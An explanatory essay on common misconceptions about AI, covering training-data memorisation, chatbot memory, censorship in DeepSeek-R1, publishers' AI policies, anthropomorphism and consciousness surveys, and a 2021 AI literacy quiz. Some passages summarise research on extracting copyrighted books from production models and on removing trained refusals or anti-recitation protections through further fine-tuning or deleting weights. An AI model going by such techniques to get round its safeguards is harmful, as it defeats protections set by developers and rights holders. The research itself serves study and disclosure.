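A language model is too small to hold a complete copy of its training data. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, would take up 40,000 gigabytes, nearly 300 times as much, and the best compression programs shrink English text only about tenfold. The model therefore can't retain most of the text, and what it does retain is mainly patterns that many texts share.

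However, models memorise some texts almost in full. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model 50 tokens from its training data and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The results vary widely between books and between models. Two of Meta's large models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, appear to have memorised most of several books, and a few books in full.

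A book's popularity partly explains how much of it a model memorises. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens. They could extract more from popular books than from others, probably because the training data contains many copies of them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) similarly reports that the tested models had memorised *The Great Gatsby* to a significant degree but had barely memorised *Orlando*. Larger models generally reproduced more.

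That paper also shows that a test for exact copies can miss memorised text. For one passage, the probability of a perfect copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five small changes was 0.863.

Companies try to stop their commercial language models from reciting copyrighted books, with mixed results. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four of these models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Counting only long, nearly exact stretches of text, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Across eleven copyrighted books, most of the experiments recovered 10% or less.

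Lin is right that most output recombines patterns from many sources, but understates how much models can copy by writing only that they can reproduce "snippets", especially stock phrases and famous passages. A commercial product can output nearly all of a novel. However, these experiments measure what a determined researcher can extract, not how often a model copies in ordinary use.

Both extremes lead to practical mistakes. An editor who thinks that all output is copied may rely on software that searches for matching text, and so miss an argument that the model has paraphrased without credit. A company that thinks its model contains no copies may underestimate its legal risk. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American cases in which judges found that training can be fair use, but also noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.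 A German court has since ruled, in a case now under appeal, that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy.

### "It remembers everything about me", or nothing

Correcting a chatbot in one conversation does not change what it tells other people, though some users believe it does. If a shop owner tells a chatbot that it has the shop's opening hours wrong, the next customer who asks will not benefit from the correction. Some users also believe that a conversation is deleted when they close the window, but the company may have kept it in a log, including any private details such as a patient's diagnosis.

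The shop owner sees that chatbots adapt within a conversation, but mistakes this contextual memory for a change in the model's weights. Correcting the shop's website would work better, because a search tool could find the new hours there. The patient is right that the model does not learn while people use it, but overlooks external memory, which is the company's storage. A setting that turns this storage off might help.

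### "Safety training is a removable filter"

Some safety measures really are filters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is a good example because anyone can download its weights and compare that version with the official app. In the app, separate software on the company's servers monitors prompts and replies, and interrupts or overwrites answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A company can remove software like this without retraining the model.

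But DeepSeek also trained the model itself to refuse such questions or give the party line. That part of the censorship is in the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model and runs it without the filters. Even a base model, before any fine-tuning, is not neutral, because it reflects the opinions and omissions of its training text.

It is certainly wrong to call R1's censorship a "filter", but "removable" is more accurate than Lin suggests in warning that developers may not be able to reverse fine-tuning without drawbacks. Lin reports that independent groups fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, and that it then refused less and kept its reasoning ability. Other groups identified the weights most closely associated with censorship and removed them, with little loss on standard tests.

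There is similar evidence about models reciting their training data. Llama 3.1's developers had fine-tuned it in ways that made this less likely. Ma and colleagues confirmed that further training could undo this protection, and found that it changed only a tiny fraction of the weights, most of them in the network's lower layers. Such results show that people can easily remove particular behaviours, at least from models whose weights they can download. Other behaviours may also have changed, since a standard test of mathematics would not reveal a shift in the model's political slant or politeness.

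An official who believes safety training is permanent because it is part of the weights may trust it too much once a company has released those weights. A user who downloads an "uncensored" version may expect the plain truth, but its answers reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the new training answers.

### Publishers' rules on AI

Academic publishers' rules about AI for authors, editors and reviewers include claims about how it works. Lin checked the policies of SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA) as they stood in April 2026. In a companion article, *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing*, Lin grants that the policies have sensible aims, such as preventing plagiarism and protecting confidential manuscripts, but objects to the claims about AI used to support them.

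| Publisher | Claim | Lin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| APS | Models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | Treats AI as a mere text-spinner and ignores tools and checking |
| SAGE, APS | Some models have no training data after a certain date, so their knowledge may be incomplete | Ignores products that search for current information |
| SAGE, APS | Models may reproduce substantial text from other sources | Suggests a lookup table and distracts from uncredited paraphrase |
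| APA | Whoever runs an AI system "will likely have access" to what users enter | Ignores differences in how products store and reuse data |
| SAGE, APS | Models cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking" | Treats such thinking as all or nothing |

Several of these claims look better in context. The APS sentence about plausible text is true, and it appears in a list of things that models "can" do, next to inventing citations. APS then tells authors to verify the content and every citation, which is the kind of checking that Lin wants. Lin files the sentences about training dates under "the average of the internet", but they are limited to "some" and make no claim about averages. APS last updated its policy in December 2023, so its age may explain some of the problems.

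The experiments with *Harry Potter* also support the warning about copied text. Lin may be right that authors are more likely to borrow an argument from an AI draft than a whole page of someone else's prose, but gives no figures for either. The publishers' claim about creative and critical thinking is certainly too unqualified, though experts disagree about whether models understand anything.

Lin's case is strongest on confidentiality. The APA's "likely" is reasonable for a company-hosted chatbot. SAGE, without that hedge, tells authors that whatever they share with tools like ChatGPT "is collected for business purposes". De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* goes further and calls it "impossible" to verify how such platforms handle data. A reviewer who runs an open-weight model on a laptop with no internet connection doesn't send the manuscript to anyone, but a blanket ban covers that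 case too. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) protects authors without making a claim about every AI system. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells editors and reviewers not to upload manuscripts to systems "where confidentiality cannot be assured" without the authors' permission.

Some errors are clearer than the ones in Lin's table. One is SAGE's phrase about "human programming". Another is in Taylor & Francis's policy, which describes generative AI tools as "of a statistical nature (as opposed to factual)". The University of Edinburgh's *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use* reproduces the policy. The contrast is wrong because a statistical prediction, such as a weather forecast, can also be factually correct.

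Psychologists disagree about journals' rules on AI use. Nicholas Eaton, who edits another APS journal, told the APS Observer that journals were introducing rules that "do not map onto how these systems actually function". Psychological Science, also an APS journal, updated its guidelines in June 2026. It asks authors to disclose whether they used AI and leaves editors and reviewers to judge whether the use was appropriate. For research on language models, it recommends an earlier article by Lin.

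Better wording alone may not change much. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had an AI policy, mostly requiring disclosure, but few authors disclosed AI use. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, and its rate did not differ detectably between journals with and without a policy.

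## Why do people form wrong ideas about AI?

People also make predictable mistakes about physics and biology, and schooling corrects only some of them. Psychologists have studied these mistakes for decades, and their experiments help distinguish the errors people make about many subjects from those caused by something specific to AI.

### Intuitive physics and biology

A metal ball shot through a curved tube lying flat on a table rolls in a straight line once it leaves the tube, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. In a study published in *Science* in 1980, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, asked university students to draw the path of a moving object in several such situations. More than half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, made striking errors. A common one was to draw the object still curving after the force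 that bent its path had gone.

In later studies, about 36% of people on average drew a curved path for the ball, as did about 49% of those with no physics education. The answers depend heavily on the setting. People told that the tube is a garden hose with water in it tend to draw a straight line. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* found that people also did better when they had to catch a real ball coming out of a tube, so a person can evidently hold a false theory of motion and still reach for the right place.

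Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the curved tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers did as well as the college students, while school-aged children did worse, so the error isn't simply a lack of knowledge either. One suggestion is that people generalise from living things, since a person running out of a spiral maze does keep curving.

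People get some ideas about biology wrong because they tend to explain things by their purpose. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". When the scientists had to answer quickly, they accepted more of these false explanations, although they still judged the control statements accurately. They accepted fewer than undergraduates did, but in a second experiment they did no better than humanities scholars. The same habit leads people to think that giraffes evolved long necks because they needed them.

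The belief that every member of a species shares an inner essence also causes misunderstanding. In *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, Andrew Shtulman (2006) had students shade drawings of English moths to show how the species darkened during the 19th century, when soot covered the countryside. A student who understands natural selection draws a mixture of light and dark moths, with the dark ones becoming more common over time. Many students instead made all the moths a little darker each time, as if the whole species were changing colour.

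Studying biology doesn't necessarily correct such ideas. In *Relations between Intuitive Biological Thinking and Biological Misconceptions in Biology Majors and Nonmajors* (2015), John Coley and Kimberly Tanner showed six false statements to 137 undergraduates. The students often agreed with the statements and often gave reasons based on purposes or essences. The link between particular kinds of reasoning and the matching misconceptions was stronger among biology majors.

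### Two models that do not fit

Children watch balls roll and animals grow long before anyone teaches them science, but they have no such experience of neural networks. So when adults meet a chatbot, they expect it to behave like something else that answers questions, either a person or an ordinary computer program, and both comparisons lead to bad predictions.

| Situation | A person | Ordinary software | A language model |
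|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the same question twice | Gives much the same answer | Usually gives the identical answer | May give a different answer if the product picks tokens at random |
| Lacks a fact | Often notices and says so | Returns no result | May produce a plausible invention |
| Succeeds at a very hard task | Can usually do the easy ones | Does what programmers wrote it to do | May still fail at an easy one |
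| Receives a correction | May remember it next week | Changes nothing unless it saves the correction | Can use it in that conversation, and later only if the product stores it |

The most popular errors seem to come from the software model. Two-thirds of the Americans in the Searchlight survey chose the database or the script, both of which an older program would use. But the survey did not offer "it thinks about the question" as an answer, which some people might have preferred.

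People have long used humans as a model for understanding chatbots. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and rearranged the sentence by fixed rules. Given "I am unhappy", a rule for sentences starting with "I am" could produce "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can respond to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant about boats.

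Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his chatbot, ELIZA, for months. He recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that when she tried it, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges. This is only an anecdote, and her wish for privacy doesn't prove that she thought the program understood her, since people also keep diaries private. Still, Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily people confided in the program, even when they knew it was a short list of rules.

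Modern chatbots are far more fluent than earlier ones. In 2022, a Google engineer said that LaMDA, its internal conversational system, was sentient. Google rejected the claim. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* puts the engineer's claim down to LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. The engineer had technical expertise, so ignorance of how software works does not fully explain the claim.

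*AI models as consciousness attributors* reports an earlier survey in which emotional expression and remarks about its own thinking made a chatbot seem conscious to people more than impressive knowledge did. But the same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. One such cue is the phrase "I might be wrong". This is awkward for developers, because a chatbot that admits uncertainty is more useful but may also look more like a mind.

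People also keep using the human model because it often helps them predict what AI will do. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes how people can predict ChatGPT's next reply quite well by imagining a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals. It connects this to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that these predictions succeed with people because beliefs and desires really exist in their brains. If such predictions also succeed with chatbots, perhaps something similar exists in the chatbot.

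People can predict some of what a language model will say by treating it as a person with beliefs, but this is poor evidence that it has beliefs, though it doesn't prove that it has none. Developers train models on human writing and then reward them for answering like a helpful assistant, so the output would resemble a helpful assistant's whether or not anything like human psychology produced it. In the same way, a reader can guess what Sherlock Holmes will say in a new story by treating him as a real detective. Thinking of the model as a helpful assistant also helps people predict mainly its tone and subject matter, and gives them little warning that it may invent a reference or forget an allergy they mentioned.

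### Companions, tools and machines

What people hear about AI can push them towards one model or the other. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested this in November 2024 on 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computing (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, 2026). They randomly assigned each participant to one of three videos or to no video. The videos were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and primer on how language models learn from data. In the rest, one video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and described suitable tasks, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

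Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The researchers grouped capacities whose ratings varied together.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
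| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised both the cognitive and the emotional ratings by about half a point. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. Even so, their emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. Most people evidently apply only part of their idea of a human mind to AI. They are fairly willing to say that a language model remembers or reasons, but much less willing to say that it feels.

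The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. Ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale, but ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall. A short account of the mechanism therefore did not lower ratings as much as a short account of companionship raised them. People who learn how a model generates text may still see no reason to deny that it "knows" things, which is reasonable given how loosely people use that word.

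In August 2025, the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had the same effect. Participants also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious AI system whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The groups differed only when Theta's answer contained a contradiction, such as that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal but that diving there is banned. Participants who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of these answers, compared with 62% for participants overall.

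The videos therefore changed what people said about AI more than what they did with it. People who see a mind in a chatbot also don't necessarily trust it more. Viewers of the tool video trusted the output of language models more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31 out of 7). *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) similarly found that people who considered a model intelligent were more likely to take its advice, while those who thought it had experiences were, if anything, less likely to.

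Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a single video immediately after people watched it. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, or what happens to someone who hears all three messages in a week, as many people do.

### How many people think AI has experiences?

A system has experiences if there is something it is like to be that system, for instance if it feels pain or sees colours. Estimates of how many people believe AI has experiences range from about a sixth to two-thirds, mostly because researchers ask different questions.

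*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a survey of 1,099 American adults from late 2024. When asked whether sentient robots or AIs already exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. The share who said yes was 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and about one in five in the 2023 wave, described in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). It barely changed while hundreds of millions of people started talking to chatbots, which suggests that fluent language alone is not enough to persuade people that AI is sentient.

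The two-thirds figure comes from a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. They asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT on a 100-point scale from "clearly not an experiencer" to "clearly an experiencer", and 67% chose a point above the bottom. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto said the results showed "the power of language". They don't quite show that, because the study did not compare people's ratings before and after a conversation with ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT more did give higher ratings, but they may have used it more because they already thought it could have experiences.

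Someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT has experiences would belong to the 67% but could easily answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking for probabilities. In May 2024, it surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Median estimate | Public | AI researchers |
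|---|---|---|
| Chance that some AI has subjective experience now (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that no AI ever will | 25% | 10% |

The public's views are fairly close to the researchers', so they are hard to call a misconception. The groups differed more on what subjective experience is needed for. Most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no task on the list that most of the researchers thought required it. The public is reasoning from humans, since every human therapist and novelist has experiences. People who reason this way and then read an excellent novel by an AI system will have to conclude either that the system has feelings or that it didn't really write the novel, though the novel alone supports neither conclusion.

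The evidence is thinner outside the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* draws on thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. It reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious", but a person can feel understood by an AI without thinking it is conscious. Between 93% and 100% of participants in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness, compared with 19–22% in Southern Europe. If those figures are even roughly right, the technology itself can't explain the difference, since people in both places use much the same chatbots.

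People can also say that ChatGPT is conscious without believing it, as *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out. A statement like "It cares about me" may be a belief, a figure of speech or a joke, and a survey will count all three as beliefs.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Part of the trouble may be that people don't notice what they are missing. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

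1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

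People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain how something worked. They also overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One reason is that "How does this work?" can mean either how to use something or what happens inside it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who wants to know which button to press and doesn't care about short-range radio waves. Someone who can answer the first question may feel able to answer the second, so a person who knows how to get a good email out of a chatbot may feel that they know how it works. This would help explain why regular users of AI were no better than the public at saying how it answers questions.

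However, the illusion may be weaker for AI than for zippers. Rozenblit and Keil found it strongest for devices with visible mechanisms, where people can see the parts and mistake this for understanding how they work. A chatbot shows users only a text box. More than half of the Americans in Pew's 2023 survey chose "not sure", which people under a strong illusion of knowledge would not do. People who have read a little about AI are probably the most likely to have the illusion.

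Experiments with AI give this some support. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who had watched a video were more confident in their ratings of AI's mental capacities than people who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7). That extra confidence is hard to justify, because the companion video moved its viewers' ratings in a different direction from the other videos. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts an experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system's decisions. They felt they understood the system but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Prediction is a better test of understanding than asking people how they feel, because a person who understands a mechanism should be able to say what it will do next.

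Chatbots may also strengthen the illusion of understanding on every other subject. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system for knowledge they already have. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, those who first got explanations from a version of ChatGPT became more overconfident about their ability to explain. People who ask a chatbot how it works run the same risk.

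### School, vocabulary, marketing and news

Few adults have ever had a lesson on AI, but this accounts better for the people who say they don't know than for those who are wrong. Lack of teaching can't by itself explain why so many more people chose the database than the human typist. Many of McCloskey's students had taken physics and still drew the wrong path. Schooling gives people a correct account to set against an intuition that comes from elsewhere.

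Some wrong ideas about AI may come from its vocabulary. AI researchers have borrowed words such as "learning", "memory", "reasoning" and "attention" from human life. In a language model, attention is a calculation of how much the processing of one token should draw on each of the others, and it has nothing to do with being alert or interested. Physicists have also borrowed an everyday word, "work". In the technical sense, a person who carries a heavy bag steadily along a level street does no work on it. But a physics teacher introduces the word with a formula, whereas some chatbots display the word "Thinking" without a definition while the user waits.

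*Deanthropomorphising NLP* argues that the claims about LaMDA are part of a wider problem, which is that scholars and journalists describe AI in human terms. This is plausible, but it's hard to say how much harm the words do. People have long said that a slow computer is "thinking" without believing it. The experiment with the three videos is relevant, but it changed the whole message, so it can't show the effect of a single word. Some alternatives to human terms are also misleading, since "retrieves" suggests a database and "computes" suggests a correct answer.

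There is better evidence that a product's description matters. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave participants the same conversational AI after telling them different things about its motives. Those who believed that it had caring motives judged it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Advertising an AI as a friend is therefore likely to lead some customers to see it as one. Marketing is a less convincing explanation for the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a database, because companies have little reason to advertise it that way. The product's design is a more likely cause, since typing a question into a box and receiving an answer resembles using a search engine, which people have done for decades.

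News coverage has made people aware of AI. In February 2026, 96% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read at least a little about it. It is harder to establish whether the news misleads them. In the survey by Pauketat and colleagues, people who read or watched more material about AI tended to see more of a mind in it. But the question covered films, comics, product descriptions and academic papers as well as news, so the link can't be attributed to news alone. People who already find AI mindlike may also seek out more material about it.

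Even accurate reporters have to rely on contradictory material. As Dreksler and colleagues note, Anthropic has begun to assess whether its models might have welfare that matters, while the head of Microsoft's AI division has called research on the subject "premature, and frankly dangerous". A reader who follows both companies closely will learn more about the dispute but still won't know which company is right.

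## Why do the right answers about AI keep changing?

Some people who got a question about AI wrong five years ago would be right if they gave the same answer today. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle gave 1,547 American adults 20 statements to mark as true, false or "don't know". Ai2's *America needs AI literacy now* reports that 16% passed and concludes that most Americans are "AI illiterate". According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, 79% thought AI could write basic programs by itself, and 70% thought it was a single program that could do a broad range of tasks. Ai2 marked both beliefs as wrong.

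The pass rate sounds worse than it is. Ai2 set the pass mark at "above 60%", while DeepLearning.AI puts it at 12 correct answers, which is exactly 60%. Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would get at least 12 right about 25% of the time, and at least 13 right about 13% of the time. The public therefore did roughly as well as random guessing would, although someone guessing this way never answers "don't know".

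### Re-marking the 2021 quiz

The survey's exact date matters for the statement about programming. Ai2 says it ran the survey in late 2021, but GeekWire gives the dates as 13 to 15 July. Two weeks before those July dates, GitHub (2021) had launched a preview of Copilot, which suggested "whole lines or entire functions" to programmers and ran on a version of Codex, an OpenAI model. Also in July, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported Codex's results on 164 short problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem, the model received a description of a function, such as one that adds 1 to every number in a list, and had to write code that passed several tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt.

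Both answers were defensible at the time. Codex failed most of these easy problems but solved more than a quarter from the description alone. Today the answer is "true", and many teachers have adapted. The Decoder's *The AI coding tutor paradox grows as educators scramble* reports that 64% of more than 700 computing educators surveyed in 49 countries had moved their teaching away from writing code from scratch.

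On the second statement, Ai2 explained that AI programs are "savants" that can do only narrow tasks, and only after extensive training. That was true of most AI in 2021, though GPT-3 was already an exception. In 2020, it could translate and answer trivia questions without special training for either (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*).

Ai2 gave completing sentences and also controlling robots as an example of what no single program could do. Ten months after the survey, DeepMind had a program that did both. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did all this by predicting tokens. Tokens numbered 0 to 31,999 stood for pieces of text, and the next 1,024 stood for quantities such as the force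 on a robot's joint, so the same calculation could produce a word or a movement. Gato was not an expert, but on about three-quarters of its 604 control tasks it got at least halfway from random play to an expert's score.

General models have improved a lot since then. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models that included one of Ai2's own. Astra still has to pause for seconds before its next movement, which is too slow for most robot tasks. The statement that AI "is a single program" is still literally false, because there are many AI programs. Some products that look like one program also contain several, such as Gemini Robotics 2, which consists of three models according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. But the 70% were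 right, or soon would be, about what one program could do.

Some right answers have also become wrong over time. In 2021, about half of the participants knew that AI could not drive a car as well as a person. Five years later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, American car insurers' research body, published a study of 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the taxis and 4.06 for people. Crashes with injuries were 81% rarer, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, although in Austin the taxis' crash rate was 4% higher than people's.

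Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles and show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers have. The company applies a 32% correction to the human figure to account for unreported crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates per million kilometres as 0.42 for the taxis and 2.34 for people. Without the correction, the human rate would be between 1.6 and 1.8, and the taxis would still have about three-quarters fewer crashes.

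The better objections are about where the taxis drive and which drivers they are compared with. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, covers areas with practically no snow, and cannot adjust for the time of day. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures may mostly reflect good sensors and automatic braking. That is a fair point about the software, but the quiz compared AI with a human driver, and human drivers are sometimes distracted and do drive old cars. "AI can drive as well as a person" is now true on many city streets, but nobody has shown that it is true on snowy mountain roads.

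Other statements never had one right answer. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, was unsure whether AI could read chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist. He had contributed to research in which a system did about as well as people, but knew that systems that succeed in the laboratory often do worse outside it. Whether AI can transcribe speech as well as people also depends on the conditions. In 2016, a Microsoft system made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls, but a noisy dinner party is harder to transcribe. Adults disagree about what emotion a face shows, so the quiz would have to specify whose answer counts when it asks whether AI can detect emotions in photos.

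The table simplifies the wording of the statements.

| Statement about AI | Ai2's answer | Responses in 2021 | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write basic programs by itself | False | 79% said true | True; disputable in 2021 |
| Is one program that can do a broad range of tasks | False | 70% said true | One program can, but AI is many programs |
| Can drive as well as a person | False | About half said false | True on many city streets |
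| Can transcribe conversations as well as an adult | False | 64% said true | Depends on the recording; disputable in 2021 |
| Can detect emotions as well as an adult | False | Nearly even three-way split | No agreed standard |
| Understands cause and effect | False | 43% said true, 32% didn't know | Experts disagree |
| Can think for itself | False | Nearly even three-way split | Experts disagree |
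| Can beat top chess players | True | About half said true | True |
| Can identify common objects in photos as well as an adult | True | About half said true | True |
| Learns from large amounts of data | True | 73% said true | True |
| Is used in smart speakers | True | 78% said true | True |

Reversing the answers on programming and on the single program would raise the average score by about one question out of 20, or slightly more. Reversing the one on driving would lower it by half a question at most. The people who gain weren't necessarily better informed in 2021. Many of the statements Ai2 marked as false claim that AI can do something, so anyone with an exaggerated idea of AI would have answered "true" to all of them and would gain when some of those answers changed. A pupil who had learned that AI programs are savants, good at only one narrow task, would now be marked wrong.

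Some published answers were doubtful from the start, rather than made outdated by progress. Start Engineering's *How to Help Students Raise Their AI IQ* gives two true-or-false questions from a workbook for high school students. The workbook marks as true the statement that AI systems can "learn and improve over time without human intervention". This is misleading for the AI that most students know, because a chatbot's weights don't change while people use it. The workbook also says that AI systems are only as good as their training data. But AlphaGo Zero, which Lin mentions, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games.

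### Knowledge that lasts and knowledge that expires

For decades, surveys have asked Americans whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and the right answer has not changed. Exceptions in school science are rare. Pluto stopped being a planet in 2006 because astronomers changed the definition. Eurobarometer's statement that the world has more than ten billion people is false now but will probably become true later this century. Its answer depends on the date, as do the answers to the questions about AI.

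Knowledge of how developers make AI systems lasts much longer than knowledge of what the systems can do. A list of things AI cannot do may need revising within months, but the 73% who knew in 2021 that AI learns from large amounts of data are still right. Gato's developers trained it in 2022 by the same basic method as a chatbot, even though its output included forces on a robot's joints. Knowledge of how AI is made has lasted for more than a decade, but it isn't permanent. In 1985, much of the best-known AI consisted of rules that programmers had written by hand, and a quiz writer might have marked "AI learns from data" as false.

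Even experts who know a lot about how an AI system was trained have to test it to find out what it can do. *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* (Bai, 2026) describes GEN-1.5, a robot model from Generalist AI. Someone demonstrates a task for 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot tries it immediately. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks. The company did not train the model to learn from demonstrations and can't say precisely why it does.

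Lasting knowledge does help people make sense of such news. The demonstration goes into the model's contextual memory, which holds 30 seconds, and doesn't change the model's weights. A reader who knows the difference between memory and weights can work out that the robot will soon lose what it just learned, unless somebody shows it again or trains it further. Without that knowledge, someone told that "the robot learns by watching" would expect it to remember the task next week.

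Questions about where people encounter AI become outdated in a different way, because wrong answers can become correct. In December 2022, Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life* asked which of several kinds of customer service uses AI. The intended answer was a chatbot, which is still correct. But the wrong options included an online survey and a contact form, and a company can add AI to either.

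Writers can keep a statement about capability true by naming the system and the date. "AI cannot write programs" is no longer true, but it will always be true that Codex solved 28.8% of those 164 problems on its first attempt in 2021. Ai2's researchers asked who would keep a national standard for AI literacy up to date, according to GeekWire.

### Judging AI by an old or weak system

People usually have no reason to retry a product that failed them, since a bad kettle, for example, stays bad. But a company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times without changing the chatbot's name, so someone who gave up on it in 2023 after it invented a reference may still be describing the 2023 model in 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how common such outdated impressions are. People who were impressed keep using the chatbot and notice when it improves. Many others have no experience of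 their own to update, since a third of Americans had never used an AI chatbot by June 2026, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

Someone who tests AI at the right time can still be misled by their choice of system. Results from a single paper by Chen and colleagues show how much the conclusions could differ between systems. Codex-S is a version of Codex further fine-tuned on correct functions.

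| What a person might have tried in July 2021 | Share of the 164 problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% |
| Codex, one attempt | 28.8% |
| Codex-S, one attempt | 37.7% |
| Codex-S, 100 attempts, keeping the one to which the model gave the highest average probability | 44.5% |
| Codex-S, 100 attempts, keeping any that passed the tests | 77.5% |

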